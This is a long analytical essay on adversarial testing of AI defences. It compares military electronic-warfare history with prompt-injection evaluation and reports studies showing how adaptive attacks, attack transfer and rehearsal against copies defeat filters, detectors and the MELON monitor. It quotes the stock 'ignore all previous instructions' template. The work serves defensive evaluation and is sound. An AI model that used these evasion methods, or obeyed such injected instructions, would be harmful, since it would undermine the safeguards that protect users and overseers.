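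Better testing might have exposed the error, but the same assumption had weakened the tests. American firms had long since stopped developing analog technology and found it virtually impossible to simulate the Soviet radars. Engineers at Echo Range had got around a similar problem in about 1970 by using transistors to imitate Soviet radars built with vacuum tubes. That worked because their simulators did the same job as the originals. But a jammer meant to disrupt the processor itself probably needs to be tested against the same kind of processor.

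The magazine blames over-optimism, a shortage of programmers and poor integration as well as the wrong forecast, and one committee member remembered the committee's forecasts as fairly accurate. The B-1B bomber shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The Air Force evaluated the design of the bomber's defensive electronics against the radar of its own F-15 fighter, as a stand-in for the radars it expected on Soviet fighters. The electronics did badly, so the Air Force added new parts to a receiver whose basic design it had never finished testing, and the combination never worked as intended. Yet the stand-in may have been a reasonable choice, since Soviet fighters did get pulse-Doppler radars like the F-15's.

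Equipment can do worse in combat than in tests because the enemy adapted, or because the test copied the tester's own equipment instead of the enemy's. One way to tell which happened is to look at how the equipment did on its first day against the real enemy. The AIM-9P would have failed that day even against a pilot who had never heard of it, and so would the jammers built for digital radars. The Wild Weasels' method of listening for launches worked until the missile crews changed their behaviour. The two problems also need different remedies. A captured flare dispenser is enough to correct a wrong idea about Soviet flares, but captured equipment can't show how a missile crew will change its behaviour next.

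Israel in 1973 and Britain in the Falklands in 1982 fit neither description well. In both wars the equipment fell short from the start, but both countries had prepared mainly for weapons other than the ones they faced. The Israelis were ready for older Soviet missiles. The British had designed their countermeasures for use against the Warsaw Pact, and these were only partly effective against Argentina's Western-built weapons, including the French Exocet, which sank two British ships.

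Expertise does not protect against mirror-imaging and may encourage it. In the lecture that the CIA reprinted, Jones recalled a leading authority on radio waves who insisted that the German beams of 1940 could not bend far enough round the earth to reach bombers over England. That opinion nearly got the flight that found the beams cancelled. Jones said British experts were repeatedly wrong about German weapons, though they were usually better in their own fields than their German counterparts. He wanted independent scientists with experience of intelligence to make the final judgment.

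### How armed forces responded

Constant Peg shows how difficult and dangerous it was to test and train against real enemy equipment. Its mechanics rebuilt aircraft recovered from swamps and deserts, and by 1985 the unit had 26 MiGs. Over ten years it flew 15,000 sorties and trained 6,000 pilots. It also crashed an aircraft roughly every thousand flying hours, an accident rate thirty times the Air Force average. The program let pilots meet their first MiG over Nevada instead of in combat, and engineers discovered surprises like the flares. But captured equipment is a sample of what the enemy had when it was lost, and the enemy may replace or modify the rest.

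Test ranges with simulated enemy radars allow many more trials, and engineers can update the simulators as intelligence improves. Williamson reports that the educated guesses built into one simulator turned out to be quite accurate when intelligence agencies examined the real radar. That is encouraging, but one participant's memory is weak evidence of how often such guesses are right.

Another response is to hide part of a system until it is needed. Wartime reserve modes are settings that a force never uses in peacetime, such as spare radar frequencies or unusual pulse patterns. Pilots' warning receivers identify a radar by comparing its signal with a stored library, so they may not recognise a radar using an unrecorded setting. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 1987 that countermeasures tend to be "perishable" once an enemy has seen them, and a hidden radar setting also loses its advantage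 soon after it is revealed.

Reserve modes are difficult to test because every realistic trial transmits the secret signal. Suppose an enemy ship or satellite has a 1% chance of recording each outdoor trial. After ten trials, the enemy has about a 10% chance of having recorded the mode. But even if all ten succeed, the testers can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A hundred successful trials would lower that limit to 3% but raise the enemy's chance of having recorded the mode to 63%. Testers can do some of the work in shielded rooms, where nobody can listen, but they can't reproduce the weather, distances and crowded airwaves of a real battle there. A force that relies on reserve modes therefore knows less about them than about the rest of its equipment, and its crews get little practice with them.

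The last response is to make changes quickly. In 1962, reconnaissance flights found that SA-2 batteries in Cuba had a newer radar that American bombers weren't equipped to jam, and within a week the Air Force had approved new hardware. In the 1970s, the Air Force began to buy warning receivers and jammers that engineers could reprogram. It badly needed them because the Soviet Union put more than 25 new fire-control systems into service between 1970 and 1987 and changed most of the old ones.

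Getting the intelligence turned out to be harder than the software. According to the USAF Test Pilot School, the Air Force staff turned down the first request for a support organisation because the request did not say where the intelligence would come from. Engineers can't update a library of enemy signals until somebody collects and analyses the signals, and that work was spread over several agencies. A shared database began operating in 1978. In 1987 the Air Force could still reprogram its equipment only in the United States. It had a project to let commanders do this near the front, but had cancelled the project by 1989.

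In these accounts, enemies learned by watching weapons in use, examining captured ones, stealing designs and noticing what stopped working. None of the accounts describes an enemy who found a weakness by reading a test plan, but this is only weak evidence that publishing test plans is safe, since armed forces seldom published them.

### Guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a target by GPS. The satellite signal is very faint by the time it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown it out. In *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to a US congressional committee, Patt (2024) said that 70% of Excalibur rounds hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, only 6% did. Patt credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence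 research group.

Other accounts confirm the fall but not its speed. In remarks reported by Defense One (2024) the same month, Patt said it had taken "a matter of a few months". In May 2024 The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the hit rate dropped from over 50% in early 2023 to under 10% over several months. The assessors warned that Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer shells later on, and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Some guided shells that don't rely on GPS also became less accurate, for reasons the newspaper could not establish, so jamming may not explain all the decline. Even so, Excalibur was probably no longer working well by late 2023, since Ukrainian troops had stopped using it.

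The shell worked against the real opponent at first, then stopped working as Russia changed its jamming. A senior American official told the newspaper that the Pentagon had expected Russia to defeat some guided weapons. An accuracy figure from the first weeks was correct at the time, but a commander still planning with it three months later would have missed most of his targets.

The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, went through more of the cycle. Ukraine received it in February 2023, and within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile.

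RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised the bombs' accuracy in March, but in April leaked American documents showed officials worrying about Russian jamming. The manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May. Russian forces stepped up their jamming over the summer, and hit rates were lowest in July. Hit rates were still above 60% for much of the year, so the new version was worth making even though the improvement didn't last.

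Some weapons held up better. Nearly 90% of the small, hard-to-intercept GBU-39 bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, but a ground-launched version did poorly. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that British Storm Shadow missiles were less vulnerable because they use two navigation methods besides GPS. The officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

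Patt argued that the side that can change its software faster has the advantage. He reported that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers achieved about 50% efficiency, while units that had to wait for a company struggled to reach 20%. Units with programmers may well be better in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to speed. His figures are also rough. In his written testimony he said a Ukrainian radio works for about three months before it needs reprogramming, but in his spoken remarks he said about three weeks.

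### What does not carry over to software

Experimenting is slow or risky for opponents in electronic warfare. A North Vietnamese crew that tried a new trick used up a missile and risked an attack on its radar, and Russian jammer crews could adjust to Excalibur only as fast as Ukraine fired it. Both also had to work out from scattered evidence whether a change had helped. Someone attacking an AI assistant can automate thousands of attempts for very little money and often sees at once whether each one worked.

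AI models and attacks on them are also easier to copy than military equipment. The Air Force needed a crashed Su-25 to learn about Soviet flares, but anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its internal parameters, and practise on it in private. A successful attack may be just a paragraph of text, which its inventor can send to others to use the same day, whereas someone has to build each jammer and drive it to the front, where it covers a limited area.

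Defenders gain from software too. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change a filter for every customer within hours, while the Air Force had to redesign a missile seeker. But models that people have already downloaded stay as they were unless their users choose to update them. A developer also can't fix a weakness nobody has reported, just as the Air Force couldn't reprogram its receivers for signals nobody had analysed.

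Physics also limits what an enemy can do to a radar. Foil has to be about the right length, and a jammer has to transmit on the frequencies the radar receives. Engineers can measure these lengths and frequencies and test across the whole range. The possible messages to a language model can't be arranged on a comparable scale, so it is harder for testers to know how much they have left out.

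## Listing what the opponent can learn about the test

The first practical step in planning an evaluation is to list what an attacker is likely to know about the test. Testers can do this even though they can't list every message he might send. In the example with ten kinds of attack, an opponent who knew which five the engineers had repaired did much better than one who had to guess, so the engineers need to know which opponent they face. Testers make a table with a row for each feature of the test, such as the attack methods they tried, and mark each row as already public, plausibly hidden, or learnable. For learnable features, they also state what learning them would take.

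Each item on the list should include what the opponent would have to spend or risk to learn it, whether money, days, failed attempts or alerting the defender. Without this, calling an item "learnable" means little, because a patient opponent can learn almost anything.

### Published methods and released data

An opponent can learn some of this from the reports developers publish with new models. These reports describe the safety tests and can reveal how much effort went into them. For example, two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's own report, as cited in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

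Public benchmarks show an attacker what to avoid. Those for prompt injection typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected attacks through a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. Many of their emails read like ordinary office mail. Fewer than 5% of attacks on existing benchmarks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. When the researchers replayed attacks from the contest, 32% succeeded.

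The organisers then released all 208,095 distinct prompts, with every defence's verdicts on them. They couldn't release one of the defences, a commercial Microsoft classifier, but its verdicts are in the data, so anyone can pick out the emails it missed without having a copy of it. The data also help people write new attacks. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, sort successful attacks into 12 families and write 500 new attacks. Without any feedback or revision, 90 of these worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

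Test material can also leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators with access to a developer's safety classifiers could learn how to get around them, and that an attacker who obtained the evaluators' notes could use what they learned. They think such leaks are unlikely, and suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and access logs. Testers should still record who has a copy of each item before marking it as hidden.

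### Questions put to the live system

The email contest gives some idea of how much effort probing takes. Participants knew in general how each defence worked, but they didn't know the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the name of the tool that sent messages. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, but after each attempt they learned which stages their email had passed.

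Teams that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions first, and those that beat a second language model that judged each email made an average of 506. The standard deviation for the classifier was 426, so a few teams must have needed a great many attempts, and most teams probably needed far fewer than 89. But the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. In one scenario, where the attacker had to steal a profit forecast from an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, 32% got past the judging model and 17% got past all the defences at once.

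Suppose the company's mail server blocks any sender after three suspicious messages. An attacker who succeeds on his 90th attempt would need 30 addresses, and one who succeeds on his 507th would need 169. That would be tedious by hand but easy with a program. A real attacker would usually get less feedback than the contestants did, so he might need more attempts.

Some secrets turned out not to matter. The organisers added a random ending to the name of the sending tool so that nobody could guess it, but one successful email asked the assistant to use "that cool tool" it had available. The attacker didn't need the name because the assistant already had it.

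### Rehearsing out of sight

An attacker who can get his own copy of a defence can test his attacks against it and send the company nothing until he is ready. Malware writers have worked this way for years. From at least 2009 until 2016, Ruslans Bondars ran Scan4You, a service that told paying customers whether antivirus products would detect their files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one customer tested malware there that thieves later used to take about 40 million card numbers from American shops. That intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer, the developer of the Citadel malware, built Scan4You's checks into his toolkit, and Citadel went on to infect more than 11 million computers.

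Legitimate scanning services share the files they receive with antivirus companies, so a criminal who tests malware there warns the defenders. Scan4You promised not to share anything. Diaz (2020) called this anonymity the service's key feature in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, the appeal court opinion that upheld the conviction.

The trade continued after Bondars went to prison. In May 2025 Dutch, American and Finnish authorities shut down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest such services in the world. According to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, the network also offered "crypting", which disguises malware from antivirus programs. A customer could disguise a file, check it, and repeat until no antivirus program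 detected it. Investigators made undercover purchases and found links to known ransomware groups.

Police and prosecutors have reasons to stress the importance of what they shut down, and they don't say how many of these attacks would have failed without the rehearsal. But the cases prove that attackers will pay to practise. An antivirus company that counted attacks on its customers' computers would have seen none of the drafts that failed in rehearsal. Similarly, a company that finds no sign of probing in its assistant's logs can't conclude that nobody is preparing an attack.

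### Practising on a similar model

Scan4You's customers could test against the real antivirus products. An attacker who can't get the model behind an assistant can practise on another one and hope his attack transfers. Whether it transfers depends heavily on the model he practises on and the kind of attack.

Attacks tuned to the internals of a small open-weight model transfer badly to the leading closed models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings of text that a program had optimised against Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. Strings written for a single task succeeded 61% of the time on that model, 22% to 25% of the time on larger models in the same family, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that doctored images also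 transferred badly. An image made with a small open model raised the success rate of harmful requests to GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%, and lowered it from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Practicing on a strong model is much more useful to an attacker than practicing on a weak one. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a contest with 464 participants and 13 models, then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to beat. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open model, worked on Opus, but the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next, which may make attacks seem to transfer more easily than they do.

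In two other 2026 studies, attacks developed against one model also worked on others. The jailbreaks in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) were developed on one open model and, replayed unchanged, drew harmful content from closed OpenAI and Google models 77% of the time. Larger open models made better practice targets than smaller ones. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra, and the trained attacker then succeeded against all six other models the researchers tried. An attacker can therefore rehearse on a strong closed model through ordinary paid access, without needing open weights.

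Having a model related to the target also helps the opponent. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed models with open ones likely to resemble them, in two cases from the same developer, and attacks transferred better than between random pairs. But attacks can also transfer between unrelated models. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on a Qwen model succeeded 57% of the time on a larger Qwen model and 50% of the time on a small Llama model from Meta. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were among the hardest to transfer to.

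Ordinary persuasive language may also transfer better than optimised strings. The emails in the *LLMail-Inject* contest, which people wrote to fool two older, smaller models, succeeded 23% of the time against GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The tasks differed from those in the Qwen3-4B experiment, so the gap between 23% and under 2% is only suggestive.

### Clues to the training data

Developers often train a model on the attacks they know about. An attacker who found out which ones could look for others. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study, warns that too much of this training could reveal which attacks were used, even to an opponent with only limited access to the finished system.

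How easily the opponent can recover training data depends on whether he has the model's weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered significant amounts of the data that developers had used to teach open models safety and other skills. Recovering memorised text is harder when the model has had safety training and the opponent wants exact passages. The best method in *Retracing the Past* (2025) succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time on such models. Even a successful extraction recovers only a sample of the data, so he can't be sure that an attack missing from the sample was also missing from the training.

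A published tokenizer, the list of word fragments into which a model splits its text, also contains clues about the text the developer built it from. If a rare string from some website has its own entry, that text probably included the website. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, used this to judge whether a given website had been included. They built 8 to 20 tokenizers of their own for comparison and were right 69% to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, an attacker must already have the website's text, and he learns little about how anyone tested the model from knowing that a developer used it.

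### Exposed data and protected models

The National Academies committee warned that an opponent who sees the training and test data, even without altering them, gains an important tool for making the system fail in use after it has passed its tests. But the committee also found that most research on attacks assumes free access to the model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections.

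The conclusions are compatible because one is about data and the other is about the model, but the first weakens the second. An opponent who has the test images but not the model can train a substitute on the images and practise attacks on it. The committee accepted that attacks developed on a more accessible model may transfer to a protected one, so its reassurance depends on the opponent having no good substitute.

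Open-weight models have made substitutes much easier to find. If a system runs on an open-weight model, the opponent already has most of it, and guarding the server hides only the later training and the filters around the model. For closed models, the committee's reassurance holds up against optimised strings from small open models, but much less well against attacks developed on strong ones. The contestants who attacked the email assistant had no access to its model's internals. The reassurance is probably still sound for a system like a radar classifier that the Air Force trained on secret recordings, if no similar public model exists. In that case, the recordings need guarding as carefully as the model.

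### The table for an email assistant

Suppose the company's email assistant can now send messages as well as read them. It runs on a closed commercial model behind a filter the company bought, and the company has published nothing about its tests. The figures below for filter attempts come from the contest, and the other figures are rough guesses like those a planner would have to make.

| Feature | Mark | How an attacker would learn it |
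|---|---|---|
| Attack templates in the public benchmarks that the model passed | Already public | An afternoon's reading |
| How the filter works in general | Already public | The vendor's documents |
| Whether the filter covers calendar invitations | Learnable | About a dozen harmless trial messages |
| Wordings that the filter misses | Learnable | About 90 attempts for a text classifier or 500 for a judging model; no risk of alerting the company if he buys his own copy |
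| Attacks likely to work on the model | Learnable | A few days' practice on a strong model, with some failures on transfer |
| Attacks that the developer trained the model to resist | Plausibly hidden | Extraction, with poor odds; becomes learnable if the weights are open |
| System prompt and tool names | Plausibly hidden | Many attempts, but he may not need them |
| Held-out test messages and the list of unrepaired gaps | Plausibly hidden | A leak or a break-in |
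| Which messages a person will review today | Plausibly hidden | A leak, which is useless tomorrow if staff draw the messages at random each day |

Even if the company has published nothing, the attacker can learn everything in the first five rows from other people's publications, from the assistant or from products on sale. People often wrongly assume that he knows nothing in that case. Microsoft trained its classifier on private data and didn't release it, yet contestants found it the easiest of the three detectors to beat.

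Testers can also make the mistake of assuming that the opponent knows everything. Dziemian and colleagues showed their contestants the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover details such as tool names, so the researchers describe the contestants' success rates, from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, as an upper bound for attacks of this type. Testers who used the 61% success rate on Qwen3-4B as a forecast for an assistant running on GPT-5 would overestimate the rate by a factor of more than thirty. They might then spend their budget on blocking strange strings of characters and leave attacks through calendar invitations unblocked. They might also give up random reviews as pointless, although an attacker has no obvious way to predict them.

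When testers can't tell whether a secret matters, they can run the same attack with and without knowledge of it. For example, if attackers who have the system prompt succeed no more often than those who don't, the company gains little by keeping the prompt secret.

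## Attacking the system with knowledge of its defences

Once testers have listed what an attacker could learn, they can give the same knowledge to someone on their own side, who then tries to break in. In the email example, this person would have the filter's documentation, a copy of the filter to practise on, and time to rewrite a message whenever the filter blocks it. An adaptive test like this takes more thought than a static test, which anyone can run by downloading a list of old attacks, because the tester has to work out how this particular defence might fail.

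### Building the test

The tester first writes down what the defence is supposed to achieve, in a claim precise enough for an attack to disprove. For a prompt injection filter, the claim might be that an attacker who knows how the filter works and can send 500 messages will not get the assistant to send a company file outside the company, and that the filter will still let through 99% of ordinary mail. "The filter protects against prompt injection" is too vague to test.

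He then looks for the part of the system that the claim depends on. If the filter gives each message a suspicion score and blocks those that score above a threshold, the defence depends on harmful messages getting high scores. Other defences depend on a model having learned to ignore instructions in documents, or on a list of actions that the assistant may take.

The tester therefore has to search for messages that score low enough to get past the filter and that the assistant would also obey. A message that meets only one of these conditions is no use to an attacker. A general-purpose attack program that looks only for messages the assistant would obey may never find one that also gets past the filter, even if many exist.

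*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for attacks as a loop of four steps: propose some attacks, score them against the defended system, select the most promising, and use those to improve the next batch. A person can run the loop by hand, or a program can run it with a language model that rewrites the attacks.

The score has to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. If the attack program learns only whether each attack worked, and every early attack fails, it cannot tell which attempts to build on. This happened in tests of *RAISED* (2026), a method of training models to resist prompt injection. Because the program had no signal to learn from, the developers did not count its failure as evidence of robustness, and claimed robustness only against static attacks. One remedy is to give partial credit. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection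 Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an attack 40% of the marks for getting the model to use the right tool and the rest for getting the details right.

Somebody then has to check the successes by hand. Suppose a grading program mistakes one failed attack in 1,000 for a success. Over a search of 800 attempts, it will record at least one false success 55% of the time, even if the defence is perfect. The problem is worse in practice because the search favours whatever gets a high score, including the grader's mistakes. When Nasr's team attacked a defence called StruQ, their program raised its score by repeating the target phrase. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score gave no information about the defence.

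Finally, the tester raises the budget until the results level off. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some tasks were much harder to hijack than others. A tester who had stopped after one attempt would have reported less than a tenth of the success rate at a hundred.

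A flat curve can also mean that the search has stopped finding new kinds of attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found that an attack program rewarded only for success settled on two templates and kept producing variations of them. They got a wider range of attacks by also rewarding the program for strategies it had not used before. When results level off, testers should therefore restart the search or try another method before trusting them.

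### How researchers broke image classifiers

Researchers developed this way of testing by breaking each other's defences for image classifiers. An attacker can often change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier mislabels it. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting such images by searching for changes that fooled both the classifier and the detector at once.

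The usual attack uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error would change if each pixel were made slightly brighter on its own. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient, nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeat.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But a slightly larger change that moves some pixels to the next level may still fool the classifier.

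Researchers call this a masked or obfuscated gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds. A defence can break the gradient, as rounding does. It can add randomness, which changes the gradient from one calculation to the next. Or it can pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. An attacker who understands the defence can often get around it, for example by leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

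Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found masked gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of masked gradients is that attacks without access to the model's internals succeed where attacks with access fail. This should not happen, because an attacker with access can always ignore the extra information.

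Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe how researchers soon began to use signs like this one as a test, treating a defence as sound if it showed none of five common signs. But the list doesn't cover every kind of masking, so a defence could pass it and still be easy to break.

By 2020 most researchers accepted that they should test their defences adaptively, but they often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, though the designers of all thirteen had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own.

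That conclusion was inconvenient for anyone who wanted to compare defences quickly. In the same year, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models and measured robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. As a minimum standard, AutoAttack was a great improvement on the designers' own tests.

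Once AutoAttack became the standard that defences had to meet, its predictability became a problem. It adapts to each model by following that model's gradients, but its methods and objectives are fixed and public, so a defence can do well by stopping its four attacks in particular. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reported an early example in *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The designers of one model had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Restarting one of the four attacks 30 times, instead of running it once, reduced it to 7.4%. The ranking now flags models that show signs of this problem.

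Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, put a simple detector in front of a classifier and found that other existing attacks then did better than AutoAttack. Anyone who tested the detector with AutoAttack alone would have overrated it. Even without cheating, if designers keep adjusting their defences until the standard test gives a good result, some will end up with defences that work mainly against that test.

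### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many went back to static tests. In October 2025, a team including Carlini, Tramèr and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published attacks on twelve defences. For most of these defences, the attack success rates reported earlier had been near zero.

Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate gradients. At the middle level he gets the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and at the lowest he gets only the output itself. They used four kinds of search:

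- Gradient search works on the model's internals, as with images. It is unreliable for text, because words can't change by tiny amounts, and the team used it on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by reward. For each target the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and the team updated it according to the results.
- Genetic search keeps a pool of promising attacks. A language model rewrites some of them, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The team allowed up to 800 queries per task.
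- Human attackers wrote their own attacks in a public contest.

The table shows the automated results. The last column gives the share of test tasks on which an attack worked, except for Data Sentinel.

| Defence | How it works | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Genetic | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Genetic | Above 95% |
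| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to stop jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Genetic | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Genetic | Above 90% for each |
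| PIGuard | Separate detector | Genetic | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that incoming text doesn't stop a model from repeating a secret phrase | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the assistant | Genetic | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

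The attack on MELON is the best example of an attack aimed at the part a defence depends on. MELON runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material. If both runs try to use the same tool in the same way, the instruction probably came from the material, not the user. An attack therefore has to work in the first run and do nothing suspicious in the second. Without a description of MELON, the search program found such attacks by luck on 76% of tasks with the Llama-3.3 70B model. When the researchers gave it a full description, it quickly learned to write attacks that behaved differently in the two runs. Its success rate rose to 95%, so keeping the design secret would have protected about a fifth of the tasks.

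The underlying model often mattered more than the defence. With no defence, the genetic search succeeded on 100% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Adding Spotlighting lowered the Gemini figure only to 99%. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model, with attack success rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defence, so the figures above 95% for the two prompting defences don't apply to it. Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a tester who relied on them could not have told any of these defences apart.

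PIGuard's 71% was better than the other detectors' results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could complete only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. The team doubted that the detectors would keep their small advantage if their owners adjusted them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. Contestants and the genetic search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Comparing a single run of the search with a crowd is somewhat unfair to the search. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. But the crowd's result is more useful to a defender, because only one person has to find an attack that works. It also shows that attacks could succeed in more than 69% of the scenarios,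 even though the search's results had mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Most individual attempts still failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. That reduction is of real benefit only to a company that can lock an attacker out after a few failures.

### Tests on agents in 2026

He et al. repeated the comparison on two small open models with seven existing defences. For each defence, they took the most successful static attack and the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defences rose from 21.7% of test cases with the static attacks to 41.8% with the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

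Not all of that increase comes from attackers adapting to the defence. The researchers ran static attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Even with no defence, the worst-case attack success rate on Qwen3-4B rose from about 46% with static attacks to at least 57.5% with adaptive ones. Averaged over all the attacks of each type, PIGuard let through 3.3% of static attacks and 33.8% of adaptive ones. It was no better than having no defence against the adaptive attacks, since the undefended model let through 32.1% of them.

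Their own defence, RETA, did much better. It trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, instead of looking for suspicious text. No adaptive attack succeeded in more than three of 40 cases (7.5%), so the true success rate for similar cases could be as high as 20%, at 95% confidence. RETA's designers ran the test themselves, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke had also passed their own designers' tests.

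*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on more realistic tasks, using 183 attacks with up to 12 rounds of revision each, and found none that was both secure and useful. Only CaMeL stopped every attack. It plans the whole task from the user's request before the assistant reads anything untrusted, so an email can't add a step to the plan. But CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary work completed from 82.5% to 33.7% on AppWorld, a set of tasks for a personal assistant. On a set of command-line tasks the share fell to zero, so stopping attacks there is weak evidence of security. The researchers also had trouble delivering some attacks to CaMeL, which may have made it look more secure than it is.

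#### Defences that restrict actions

CaMeL belongs to a family of defences that let the model read anything but limit what it can do. Progent, another of these, checks every tool call against a set of rules. An attacker can beat a filter by finding words that it passes, but to beat Progent he has to reach his goal through actions the rules allow, or get the rules changed.

Narisetty and colleagues wrote a protocol for testing such defences. The attacker knows the rules and may forge the labels that record where data came from, trick the user into approving an action, or leak information through side channels, such as whether a task ends in an error. Testers also record how much ordinary work the assistant still completes and how often it has to ask the user for permission, because users who are asked about every action will soon approve every request.

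They then tried part of this protocol on Progent. A language model can loosen Progent's rules during a task, so they aimed their attack at that model, disguising the harmful action as a routine step that had already been approved. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent. With Progent, a standard attack succeeded in 4.2% of cases and the adaptive attack in 2.6%.

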